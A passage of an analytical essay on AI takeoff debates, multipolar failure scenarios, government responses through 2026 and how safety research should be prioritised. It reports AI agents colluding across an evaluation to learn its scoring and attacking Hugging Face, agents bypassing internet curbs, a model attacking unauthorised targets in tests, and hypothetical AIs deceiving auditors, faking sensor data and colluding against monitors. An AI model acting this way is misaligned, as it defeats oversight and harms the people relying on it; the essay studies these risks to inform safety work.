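In these exchanges, the idea that competition could itself be the cause of a catastrophe received the least attention of the three.

### How governments have responded

Yudkowsky's guess that governments would not react was wrong if taken literally, because legislators in the European Union, California and New York passed laws on AI risk before any AI catastrophe. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. California's law, in force since January 2026, makes the largest developers publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents. They must also summarize for the state the catastrophic risks from using their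 models internally. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027.

The laws are weak where Yudkowsky would expect them to be. The EU can make a developer withdraw a model from the European market, but it has little power over a prototype that never leaves the laboratory. California does cover internal use, but mainly by requiring developers to provide information, and its fines are capped at $1 million per violation. European governments have also delayed the duties for high-risk uses of AI, which will now begin in December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). Those duties will begin more than six years after the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, whereas Yudkowsky expected less than five years between roughly human-level AGI and world-ending AI.

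The US federal government has relied on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Two weeks earlier, he had dismissed the idea of any guardrail other than a strong, smart president (Axios, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*). On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". It is too early to tell what Clayton will do.

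Britain is a better example for Ngo. Its AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release and found that, with some safeguards switched off, the model attacked targets it had no permission to attack in 29% of simulated runs (*GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, The Next Web). Here a government agency did useful testing early, which is close to the opposite of what the FDA did with Covid tests. But testing does not give the agency power to stop a release, and Britain still has no law on frontier AI.

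The agreement between the United States and China counts both for and against what Yudkowsky said. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents on 25 September, along with a series of talks, the next due by November. Yudkowsky had doubted that two hostile powers could still set up anything like the Cold War hotline, and the new channel looks very much like one. He had also said that two governments somewhere might hold a high-level discussion between cabinet officials. Little more than that has happened so far, and neither country has agreed to limit what its companies build.

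His more careful forecast, that governments would do no better than they had on pandemics before 2020, is harder to refute than it sounds, because governments had prepared for pandemics. They had international health regulations, stockpiles and written plans, and in 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States and Britain as the two best-prepared countries. A government can therefore pass laws, found institutes and hold talks without being ready. Governments have now made preparations for AI, but no emergency has shown whether they work.

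Ngo's forecast is also unsettled, but governments have so far made much less effort than he expected. They spent trillions of dollars on Covid and closed much of their economies, but have done nothing comparable about AI. His idea that alarming examples would move governments to act looks more accurate. The White House accord and the agreement with China both came within three months of an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face, though we cannot be sure that the attack caused either.

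MIRI now asks governments to do much more than Yudkowsky expected of them in 2021. *Seth Herd's Shortform* describes MIRI's strategy as trying to stop AGI research entirely, while knowing that this will probably fail. The strategy is consistent with Yudkowsky's forecast, since an unlikely plan can still be the best one available. But it means MIRI now treats the race as something people should try to end by agreement.

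Developers have also slowed down without government orders. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI says that it paused part of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In late September it paused most work on its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks over the summer. So leading companies can pause work while competing with each other, at least after their own AI has alarmed them.

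Not all of their rivals stopped with them. Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, days after OpenAI's second pause, though Google restricted access at first. In February 2026, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* had reported that Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Yudkowsky had predicted almost exactly this behaviour. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate its pace, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that a general slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns.

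## The argument that many interacting AIs are a danger of their own

Those companies were arguing about how to avoid losing control of their AI. Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks competition could be fatal even if every company's AI did more or less what the company asked. He argued this in March 2021, half a year before the MIRI conversations, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. The post is a well-known example of multipolar analysis, which studies risks from interactions among many AIs, companies and states rather than from one system's goals.

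### The production web

Critch describes a future in which humanity dies out, although no single person, company or AI is the cause:

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language with planning. Competing companies use it to build management assistants, which recommend more profitable decisions and soon manage staff directly.
2. Companies that keep human managers fall behind, so nearly every industry adopts the software.
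3. The most automated companies negotiate faster than the rest and trade more and more with each other. Between them they cover materials, property, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing, so this "production web" needs nothing from companies outside it.
4. One of them builds an engineering assistant that can improve the management assistant. Within a few years, software and robots replace the workers at most of these companies, who leave with generous payments.
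5. Banks are too slow for the companies, which switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail. Nobody can make a legal case that the companies do harm, because they sell people excellent goods at very low prices.
6. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the factories are well defended and people depend on them. Industry gradually uses up or ruins the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines do not.

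Critch then changes the details of the story but keeps the same ending. In one version, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In another, banks keep up by automating themselves and governments demand detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract the automated companies, and those countries' economies boom. Stricter countries have to follow or lose influence. A much faster version starts with bargaining software that anyone can copy, and self-replicating factories begin to cover the Earth early in the second year.

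He calls the pattern these versions share a "robust agent-agnostic process". It is robust because it continues when someone interferes with one participant, and agent-agnostic because it hardly matters who carries out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and different people may lead at different times. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped with the concept, said that market roles such as producer and consumer explain these outcomes better than the decisions of particular firms do.

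Competitive pressure keeps the production web going. A company that slows down to keep people involved loses business to one that doesn't, so persuading a single company to stop changes little. Critch says it is sometimes easier to talk a whole group out of going to a restaurant than to talk one person out of it. He therefore thinks people arguably need to reduce the pressure itself as well as make each AI care about human survival.

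He also gives a military example. Two countries each build a system to detect attacks, and each promises to answer an attack by annihilating the other. One system malfunctions and everybody dies. The result is the same whether the machine launches the weapons or a person does so after reading its false report. Better sensors would make the accident less likely, but the danger also comes from the countries' reliance on threats to deter each other.

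### Are the AIs in the story aligned?

Christiano asked in the comments why the companies' shareholders die with everyone else in the story. If the AIs were trying to do what the shareholders wanted, he would expect them to put as much effort into securing food and oxygen as into building factories. He would also expect an AI chief executive to tell the board where things were heading. He concluded that the AIs could do much better for their owners, know this, and don't care. That makes them badly misaligned by his definition, and he thought the story was dangerous only to the extent that they are misaligned. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, had made a similar objection.

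Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. He imagines that the AI chief executive at first meets the board regularly to check that it is still doing what they want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to carry on without them, even if it warns that it will then follow the board's wishes less closely. Every board wishes the others would stop dropping these meetings, but the boards fail to agree to stop. Critch also warned against treating nearly perfect alignment as perfect, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero rather than 1.

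His arithmetic is correct, but it applies only if errors accumulate uncorrected. At 0.9999 per decision, alignment would fall to 99% after a hundred decisions without a check and to 37% after ten thousand. The result therefore depends heavily on how often decisions are checked, and the boards in his story give up those checks.

Christiano was not persuaded. He considered an assistant clearly misaligned if it keeps its owner happy from day to day while drifting away from what the owner really wants, or if it does good things only when somebody can check.

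The two men were partly arguing about the meaning of a word, but another commenter pointed out that their disagreement also depended on a factual question, which is how much work the checks take. If a small team can do them in a couple of days, the AI was only slightly misaligned to begin with, and the boards are reckless to skip them. If they take a large fraction of the effort that training the AI took, Christiano is right that nobody had solved alignment.

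They also disagreed about how much caring about people puts an organisation at a competitive disadvantage. Critch expected organisations that only want more resources to outcompete those that also want, for example, people to have good relationships with their children. Christiano replied that if others reinvest 99% of their income and you reinvest 95%, your share of the economy falls by only about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the share reinvested, the loss is nearer a third, because 10,000^(0.95/0.99) is about 6,900, which strengthens his case. But the loss is this small only if protecting people takes little of your income. If it took half, the same formula would leave you with about 1% of your original share.

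Critch agreed that supporting humans takes very few resources in the long run, but he worried about the early part of takeoff, when small advantages might add up without seeming serious enough for leaders to meet about them. He imagined two cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. A group within A puts efficiency above everything else and makes A more productive, and B copies that group to keep up.

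Christiano asked why this group would do better than people who invest just as much but care what the wealth is ultimately used for. He also doubted that American and Chinese industries would cooperate better than their governments do, because an American firm that gave its methods away to Chinese competitors would lose out. Critch replied that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. That is possible, but it doesn't explain why two countries' automated industries would bargain better than the people who own them. The production web scenario needs such an explanation if its AIs are supposed to be serving those people.

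Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures will gradually give up control of their technology until humans die out this century. He estimated at most about a 3% chance that a single system will take over the world.

Christiano has said that competitive pressure to develop AI is in some sense the only reason there is a problem, because otherwise people who disliked the risk could opt out. He also told Filan that the possibility of failing at alignment makes the future perhaps 10% or 20% worse in expectation, and that this accounts for a minority of the ways humanity may fall short of its potential.

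### Christiano's own failure stories

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano expects machine learning to make people better at getting whatever they can measure, which could lead to a slow catastrophe as what they can't measure suffers. He argues that training may also produce influence-seeking patterns of behaviour, much as competition does in economies and ecosystems, and that these could cause sudden breakdowns. He thinks catastrophe will probably not come from one malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly takes over.

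Critch's post prompted Christiano to publish a more detailed story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, in April 2021. In the story, AI systems run factories, design robots and invest money, and people soon understand so little of this that they judge it only by results. In some early failures, a financial adviser puts its client into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that does not exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city on condition that the enemy makes the city's communications look normal.

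People respond by penalising any AI whose deception is later discovered, and by adding more cameras and auditing the auditors. These fixes work for a long time, but the AIs are learning to make sure that nobody reports trouble, and people gradually lose the ability to tell real warnings from false ones. In the end, machines hack or destroy the sensors and replace the data with good news, so that every measurement looks perfect even though people are dead or powerless.

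For much of the story, people could still shut everything down. They don't, because a country that stopped alone would become militarily irrelevant, and its AIs can show it good forecasts of what would happen if China continued. But Christiano insists that each machine is misaligned, because each looks for plans that people will judge good in hindsight. He explicitly denies that they are helpful machines hindered by their interactions.

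He also thinks the danger depends on takeoff speed. The story takes about three years to go from a rather strange world to runaway progress. He thought a faster change would be much scarier and a slower one much less scary, because people would have time to solve the problems. Critch thinks the harmful processes he describes can arise at any speed.

Shah reviewed both stories for his newsletter and thought each needed failures of both coordination and alignment. He wrote that the stories would no longer be very plausible if people greatly reduced either kind of failure.

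### Two firms and their advisers

Much of the disagreement between Critch and Christiano is about whether AIs that serve their owners well would also help those owners notice a shared disaster and negotiate their way out of it.

Two firms share a market worth 20. Keeping people in charge of its AI costs a firm 2. If only one firm removes this oversight, it becomes faster and takes 14 of the market, leaving 6 for the other. Each firm that removes oversight also raises the chance of a disaster by 10 percentage points. The disaster would cost each firm 30, so every removal costs each firm an average of 3.

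| | B keeps oversight | B removes oversight |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps oversight** | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 1, B gets 11 |
| **A removes oversight** | A gets 11, B gets 1 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

Whatever its rival does, a firm gains 3 by removing oversight. But if both remove it, each gets 4 instead of 8.

Now suppose that each firm has a capable AI adviser that serves it honestly. Without advice, executives who overlooked the disaster would expect each firm to get 10 if both removed oversight, and would see no reason to negotiate. The advisers tell them that each would actually get 4. Both firms now want an agreement, but each would still gain 3 by breaking it.

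The advisers can also help with this by designing inspections and fines. If inspectors catch half of all violations, any fine above 6 makes cheating unprofitable. If the advisers can examine each other's records and catch 90%, a fine of 3.4 is enough.

If the disaster is bad enough, firms have reason to keep oversight without an agreement. If it cost each firm 80, a firm that removed oversight alone would get 6 instead of 8, and it would do better to keep oversight even if its rival did not. Shulman made a similar argument under Critch's post. He argued that honest AI advisers would tell the leaders of the major powers that they themselves were about to die, and that there are few enough such powers to strike a bargain. He thought this would be more like avoiding nuclear war than agreeing on climate policy.

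If there were many firms and each added only one percentage point to the risk, a firm that removed oversight would lose 0.8 in expectation and gain 6 in the market. Shulman's argument therefore applies better to a few governments than to hundreds of companies, though he expected those governments to control the companies.

Good advisers do not remove every danger. If the disaster would hurt the public but spare both firms, each adviser could serve its owner perfectly by recommending that both firms remove oversight. Competition law may also forbid rivals from agreeing to slow down, as Critch mentioned. The example also assumes that the advisers stay trustworthy, but the firms use oversight to keep them that way, so a firm that removes oversight before asking for advice may get bad advice. This is the strongest part of Critch's case, because the pressure to compete could weaken the systems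 that Christiano expects to help.

An AI adviser may also be honest but bad at negotiating. One commenter imagined military AIs that sincerely persuade their governments to make hair-trigger threats, which lead to a war that neither side can stop. Others doubted that leaders would irreversibly hand such decisions to incompetent systems, or that AIs this powerful would fail to foresee the danger. The commenter replied that leaders might trust an AI with war because it had done well at other things. Kosoy thought that people with aligned AIs could ask them to design successors that cooperate better. That would work if there were time before a crisis, but a fast takeoff might not leave that time.

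### Superintelligences that leave humans out

Critch worries that AIs will fail to cooperate, whereas Yudkowsky worries that they will cooperate with one another and not with humanity. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, published in June 2022, he expects this of twenty superintelligences with different goals. He argues that people could not join their agreements, because people cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code and so cannot tell whether it will keep a promise.

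He therefore thinks that having AIs guard each other offers no lasting protection. Suppose one AI checks another's designs for hidden weapons. Once both are capable enough to predict each other's behaviour, they can agree to let the weapons through and divide the world between them.

This argument goes against a common hope that a world with many AIs would be safer because at least one of them is likely to be aligned. If each AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, a world with ten AIs has a 65% chance of containing at least one that is. That calculation assumes the ten chances are independent. If all the developers use the same methods, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and the true figure could be close to 10%.

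Yudkowsky's argument depends on the AIs being able to verify each other's intentions much better than people can, and on people having nothing to offer that the AIs could not take. Most importantly, it depends on none of the AIs representing humanity. If one of the twenty were faithful to human interests, it could bargain on our behalf, and an agreement among the superintelligences might reserve something for us. His argument also allows for a period before AIs can coordinate in this way, when people might still benefit from having them watch each other.

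Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect that very capable AIs could reach agreements that people could not. They disagree about whose interests those agreements would serve, so their disagreement is again about single-system alignment. Critch, by contrast, doubts that the agreements will come in time.

### Critch on pivotal acts

Critch argued in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions: Negative Consequences and Fallacious Arguments* (April 2022) that a laboratory planning a pivotal act against every other AI project gives the others good reason to distrust it and race against it. He thought such a plan would also damage trust among the laboratory's own staff.

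In the two-firm example, this effect could be large. Suppose a firm that keeps oversight when its rival doesn't can now expect the rival to shut it down, so it loses 10 instead of gaining 1. Removing its own oversight too would then leave it better off by 14 instead of 3, and the two firms would need much heavier fines to keep an agreement.

Critch also thought people were wrong to conclude from the danger that one laboratory should force the world to change course, even if the world badly needed to. A laboratory could demonstrate the danger and leave enforcement to governments. In *Pivotal Outcomes and Pivotal Processes*, published that June, he recommended looking for ways to divide the change among many people and institutions.

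In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky in effect replied that nobody had found a pivotal act that an AI weak enough to be safe could perform, and he believed that none exists. This is a reasonable challenge to anyone proposing a single gentle act, but it rules out many smaller measures only if one also accepts his low opinion of governments. Critch did not show that his slower process would finish before someone built a fatal AI.

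### Petrol stations, institutions and 1,200 agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, which Lewis Hammond and dozens of colleagues published in February 2025, describes several ways groups of AIs can fail. AIs with the same goal may fail to coordinate, AIs with different goals may fight, and AIs that ought to compete may collude. In one demonstration, AI drivers that had learned different countries' road conventions often failed to coordinate, although either driver could have seemed competent when tested alone.

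The best evidence of collusion comes from much simpler software. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations that had begun to set their prices by algorithm. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both used algorithms. When both did, the owners gained and motorists paid more. The researchers could not directly observe which stations used algorithms, so they inferred it from changes in how stations set prices. If they are right, testing one station's software on its own would not have revealed the effect.

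Effects like these are real, but they are much less severe than extinction. In 2021 Shulman also questioned whether technical research on groups of learning agents would help much, since aligned AIs could do that research themselves once they were clever enough. He thought the more important coordination problems would come earlier, among the people developing AI. His objection is fair when applied to preparing for problems that only much later systems will have, but it doesn't apply to studying harm that software already causes.

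In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose influence even if AIs neither collude nor fight one another. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people largely because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and think. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, and the changes reinforce each other. For example, automated companies might use their wealth to win laws that favour them, which would make them richer still. Oil states are a partial parallel, because a government that lives off oil revenue depends less on its taxpayers and can more easily ignore them.

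Testing one AI would not reveal this danger, because every AI might be doing its job well. But Kulveit and his colleagues argue that the danger exists and do not measure it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, cited Christiano's and Kosoy's replies to Critch. He doubted that humanity would lose control in this way if developers could align individual AIs at little extra cost, and was more worried that a few people would use AI to seize power. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit complained that critics often move the hard part of the problem elsewhere, for example by leaving it to future AIs.

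Greenblatt's objection is strong for people who own or control aligned AIs. It is weaker for people who have little property and whose government no longer needs them, since an AI aligned with their ruler might help the ruler do without them. *Gradual Disempowerment* is therefore more convincing as a warning that many people could lose their influence than as a warning that everyone will.

The most dramatic case so far is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, investigated it and reported in August that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had communicated during an evaluation that should have kept them apart. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 agents joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main aim was to find out how the evaluation was scored.

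Testing a single agent might show that it was willing to break rules, but not how quickly a discovery could spread from one agent to others. Suppose each agent had a one in a thousand chance of finding a way out of its test. An evaluator who tested one agent would almost certainly not see this happen. If 1,200 agents each tried separately, there would be a 70% chance that at least one found a way out. If the agents could communicate, that one could tell all the rest.

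The incident is a good reason to test agents in groups, but it doesn't support Critch's claim that competition could ruin people whose AIs serve them well, because the agents all belonged to one company and were doing something it did not want. Agents that cooperate without their developer's knowledge are closer to what Yudkowsky described, although these were far from superintelligent. Researchers would have to run the same agents on the same tasks, with and without a way to communicate, to find out how much the communication contributed.

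## Whether views on takeoff decide what to research

Researchers have to choose between experiments like these and many other ways of making AI safer. Alexander had suggested that their views on takeoff should guide this choice. The speakers in 2021 supported this idea less than one might expect, given that they had just spent weeks arguing about takeoff.

### What the speakers said

On 21 September Yudkowsky asked Christiano whether AI worried him more than bioengineering. Christiano said it did, partly because he expected AI to be a much bigger deal and partly because of alignment. He argued that wiping out humanity with a virus takes deliberate and fairly competent malice, whereas people can create powerful competitors with different goals by accident and will avoid it only if they try. Yudkowsky said that for him, much of the threat came from AI hitting harder and faster and becoming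 too strong for anyone to adjust. Christiano answered that the danger is "nearly totally orthogonal to takeoff speed", but added that fast takeoffs are a big reason preparing in advance is more useful.

Christiano thought takeoff speed had little bearing on whether to worry, but some bearing on when to do the work. Later that day he guessed there was perhaps a 50% chance he would look at the state of alignment near the end and think "oh no this is bad", though even then he did not expect to believe in a fast takeoff.

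Yudkowsky's position is less clear. He repeatedly denied that a slower takeoff would save anyone, though it should be less dangerous if speed is a large part of the threat. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he allowed that some limited AI might have a huge impact before AGI arrives, but asked "how does this modify that we all die?" He also thought it hardly mattered whether mediocre self-improvement came an hour or a month before excellent self-improvement.

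Yudkowsky's talk with Shah in November suggests an explanation. He imagined DeepMind's researchers catching their AI trying to manipulate people and recognising this as a warning. In his scenario, they can suppress the behaviour but cannot fix its cause, and meanwhile AGI gets easier for everyone else to build. He thought extra time would help little because people could do very little with it.

Shah was asked about priorities most directly. In MIRI's question session, a reader called Matthew Barnett asked alignment researchers how much various changes of mind would affect their work. Shah gave these answers:

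| If Shah learned that… | Effect on his work |
|---|---|
| The period of explosive progress would be slower | None |
| Powerful AI would take twice as long to arrive | Perhaps more unusual alignment theory, for example at ARC |
| Powerful AI would arrive in half the time | Not much |
| The outcome would be more unipolar | A little more effort to predict which laboratory would build AGI, so that he could be there |
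| Misalignment would do half as much damage | None |

Shah's answer about slower progress covered only the explosive period, not the years before it. He also warned that the real effect would depend on why he had changed his mind. Suppose a researcher comes to expect an abrupt takeoff because she has seen a small design change make an AI far more general. The same discovery gives her a reason to doubt that experiments on today's models will apply to later ones. She should probably change her plans because of what she learned about AI, rather than because of the timing of takeoff.

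Shah thought his biggest disagreement with Yudkowsky was over how hard alignment is, more than over whether the world could coordinate. In the question session, he said that some unknown amount of oversight makes a trained AI do what its overseers intended, and that the risk depends mainly on whether developers have that much. Soares was less sure that "difficulty" was the right word, because he suspected that Shah might not be thinking about the same problems as Yudkowsky.

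But Shah did connect how smoothly AI improves to one research question, whether fairly narrow AI could help with alignment research. In Shah and Yudkowsky, he says he wishes the debate had focused more on that question. He expected AI to move gradually from shallow rules of thumb to real planning, and thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change. If the change is gradual, AI may be a useful research assistant for a long time before it can plan a takeover. So Shah could care a good deal about continuity even if he was indifferent to the speed of the explosive period.

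Another reader asked why the participants had bothered with the discussion, since nearly everyone seemed to put the risk above 5%, which was already enough to justify working on global coordination. Rob Bensinger replied that many decisions depend on more than whether AGI is risky at all. His first example was the kind of difficulty alignment presents. It might be like writing a secure operating system that has to work the first time, or like the engineering side of the Manhattan Project, and the two call for different work.

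### Preparing for the fast case

Christiano's remark about advance preparation has a precedent from 2014, when Cotton-Barratt and Ord argued that a slow takeoff would be safer but that technical researchers should nevertheless concentrate on a fast one. They reasoned that in a slow takeoff, researchers would see what kind of AI they were dealing with, which could make their work several times more valuable. Society would also take the problem seriously and might do hundreds of times as much safety work as had been done before, so an extra year of work by one person in advance would hardly matter. In a fast takeoff, nearly all the safety work available would be what people had done beforehand.

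As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose alignment needs somewhere between 1 and 1,000,000 units of work, and each tenfold range in between is equally likely. There are six such ranges, so each tenfold increase in total work adds one sixth to the chance of success.

| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Total work done in time | 100 units | 10,000 units |
| Chance that this is enough | 33% | 67% |
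| Gain from one more unit today | 0.07 percentage points | 0.0007 percentage points |

People are twice as likely to succeed in the slow takeoff, but an extra unit of work is worth a hundred times as much in the fast one. A researcher who gave a fast takeoff only a 5% chance should still work mainly on that case.

The result depends heavily on uncertainty about how hard the problem is. If researchers were confident that alignment needed between 5,000 and 15,000 units, an extra unit would matter only in the slow takeoff, because people would fail in the fast one anyway. When a commenter asked about this under the post, someone replied that pessimism about alignment should change the conclusion only modestly, because none of the arguments about its difficulty was very robust. That was a reasonable answer in 2014, but it would not have satisfied Yudkowsky in 2021, since he was confident that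 the problem was very hard.

Yudkowsky also doubted that society would respond in the way this argument assumes. Christiano's essay says that people will probably be "freaking out" before very powerful AI arrives. Yudkowsky compared this to Covid, which alarmed people, but rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories once they had most of their own vaccines. He thought AI safety researchers liked to imagine that an alarmed public would suddenly adopt all their favourite policies. His pessimism about governments counts against one argument for concentrating on fast takeoff, as his own institute did. That argument is much weaker if alarm multiplies useful safety work by three rather than by several hundred.

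Cotton-Barratt and Ord gave different advice about strategy, by which they meant decisions that could change how fast takeoff is. They said that people making those decisions should not assume a fast takeoff. Their example is AI modelled closely on the brain. Such an AI would be hard to understand, which would be bad in a fast takeoff, but it might also have trouble understanding and improving itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. Suppose people survive a slow takeoff 60% of the time and a fast one 20% of the time. If both are equally likely, their overall chance of survival is 40%. If brain-like AI halved their chance in a fast takeoff but cut the probability of one from 50% to 20%, their overall chance would rise to 50%. Someone who assumed a fast takeoff would consider only the drop from 20% to 10%, and so would reject brain-like AI even though it improves the overall chance.

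### Working with people who are not yet worried

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research reached a different view of technical work in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work on AI x-risk* (2022). He argued that in a fast takeoff, the danger never becomes much more obvious than it is now, so the people who already worry about it will do most of the alignment research and need only solve the technical problem. In a slow takeoff, companies run into many alignment problems in ordinary products and work on them for commercial reasons. People who worry today should then try to predict which problems the companies will neglect, which depends partly on what will be obvious to other people, and when.

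Shlegeris agrees with Cotton-Barratt and Ord that other people will do most of the work in a slow takeoff. But even a large amount of work can leave some problems neglected. A company will quickly fix an assistant that insults its customers. It has less reason to look for an AI that passes every test and would misbehave only if it had a real chance to seize power, because customers haven't complained about that. If researchers put as little effort into such a problem in a slow takeoff as in a fast one, an extra unit of work on it is worth about the same in both, and the factor of a hundred no longer applies.

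Redwood's later work on "AI control" benefits from gradual progress in AI. From 2023, Shlegeris and his colleagues studied how developers could safely use an AI that might be trying to deceive them, for instance by having a weaker but more trustworthy model check its code. The method is most valuable while AI is capable enough to be useful but not to defeat the checks, and a gradual takeoff should make that period longer.

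A slow takeoff is not a reason to wait, though. Developers can watch their software misbehave for years without finding out how to fix it, and competitors may take years more to adopt a fix. If solving alignment took 15 years and getting everyone to adopt the solution took another five, researchers would have to start ten years before a ten-year takeoff began.

### When a belief changes the ranking

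A belief about takeoff matters to somebody's priorities only if it changes which project comes out on top. Take two projects with these invented values:

| | Value in a fast takeoff | Value in a slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Project A | 10 | 4 |
| Project B | 2 | 8 |

Project A is the better choice if the probability of a fast takeoff is above one in three. Alexander attributes exactly that probability to Christiano, who would therefore have no reason to prefer either project. Kokotajlo, at 70%, should choose A, which would be worth 8.2 to him against 3.8 for B. But if A were worth 9 in a slow takeoff instead of 4, it would be the better choice at any probability, and all three men could start work without first agreeing about takeoff.

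A researcher's skills can also matter more than her views on takeoff. Someone who gives a fast takeoff a 10% chance would value A at 4.6 and B at 7.4. But if she were twice as good at A as at B, A would be worth 9.2 to her, and she should choose it.

*Single-system alignment* looks most like the project worth 10 and 9. In an abrupt takeoff, one misaligned AI may be enough to kill everyone. In a gradual one, people have to rely on many AIs, including any they use to monitor the others. Shah's plan in the question session was to find an alignment method that adds little to the cost of building an AI, get everyone to use it, and have governments deal with anyone who doesn't. A cheap method is useful at either speed. A careful company can adopt it without losing the race if takeoff is fast, and competing companies are more likely to agree to add 1% to their costs than 50% if takeoff is slow.

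Takeoff may have more influence on the kind of alignment research people should do. MIRI was known for agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner would make decisions or think about itself. This work could apply to an AI whose design nobody has foreseen. If takeoff is gradual, dangerous systems will probably resemble the ones before them, which favours studying neural networks directly and correcting mistakes along the way. But someone who expected a neural network to take off abruptly would also have a reason to study neural networks. The choice of research therefore depends at least as much on what kind of system AGI will be as on how suddenly it arrives.

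*Experiments on current models* are valuable if what researchers learn from weak AI still holds for strong AI. Yudkowsky told Shah that he expected an AI's competence, but not its willingness to accept correction, to carry over from safe training tasks to dangerous ones. Shah was not confident either way about whether such an AI would be safe. If Yudkowsky is right, a ten-year takeoff could give researchers ten years of reassuring results followed by a disaster. If he is wrong, experiments done before takeoff could be very useful even if takeoff lasted only two months.

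Even so, Yudkowsky saw some value in experiments. He wanted to test his own ideas for making neural networks more transparent if somebody provided the staff and computers. At the usual success rate of 5%, he said, testing 60 of them might produce three that worked. But he did not expect greater transparency to be enough, because people who could see that their AI was planning to kill them would still not know how to make it stop.

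Views on takeoff could also reverse which experiments and safeguards come first, because they affect whether people expect disaster before or after an AI is deployed. Shah guessed that if AI caused an existential catastrophe, there was about a 95% chance that the AI would already be in use. Developers probably watch an AI less closely once they have deployed it, and he expected more than 99% of its inputs to come after that point. This favours monitoring deployed AIs. In Yudkowsky's scenario, a single prototype could escape before it had any customers, so someone who finds that scenario likely should put more effort into securing laboratories.

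Multi-agent research is worth more if several AIs have comparable power for a long time, which depends on how long takeoff lasts compared with the leader's lead. Even then, people who agree with Shulman would give it low priority, because they expect aligned AIs to solve most later coordination problems. A strong belief in gradual takeoff would not change their minds unless they also accepted something like Critch's claim that the harm could come before good AI advice does.

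For *governance*, it is unclear whether work done now matters more if takeoff is slow or if it is fast. Alexander thought that people who expect a slow takeoff should put more effort into steering governments. But governments will have more reason to act on their own in a slow takeoff, so by Cotton-Barratt and Ord's reasoning, an early campaigner matters more if takeoff is fast. The answer probably depends on the type of policy. A government cannot set up chip inspections or negotiate a treaty during a two-month takeoff, so it needs them beforehand. Advising officials on each new accident is mainly useful if takeoff is slow enough for there to be a series of accidents.

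### What Christiano and Shah did next

In December 2021, a few weeks after the last debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano, Cotra and their colleague Mark Xu published *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. It describes an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault while the owner watches through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The AI might know this, but if people train it to give answers that look right to them, it could learn to report what a person watching the screen would believe. Christiano, Cotra and Xu wanted a training method that would make the AI report what it knows.

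"Eliciting Latent Knowledge", a report from ARC, looks for a method that would work in the worst plausible case. One person proposes a way of training the AI, another describes how it might fail, and they start again if the failure is believable. A method that survived would be useful whether takeoff was fast or slow. ARC later paid $274,000 in prizes for proposals, although nobody solved the whole problem. In MIRI's question session, Matthew Gray, who sympathised with Yudkowsky's pessimism, praised the project as a great example of people trying to break their own ideas.

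The problem is also close to Christiano's failure story of April 2021, in which machines replace the sensor data with good news. His account of a gradual takeoff included a problem with single systems from the start, so he didn't need to believe in a fast takeoff to find it urgent.

ARC's work on evaluations is more closely connected to his view. A team under Beth Barnes tested GPT-4 before its release in March 2023 to see whether it could copy itself to other computers and gather resources. The early versions they tried could not. Barnes's team became the independent organisation METR later that year, and in 2024 Christiano became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Testing each new model makes most sense if dangerous abilities first appear in weak forms. If an AI could go from harmless to decisive between one test and the next, the tests might give little more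 than false reassurance. Evaluators can reduce this problem by testing more often and by testing models that companies use only internally, but they cannot remove it entirely.

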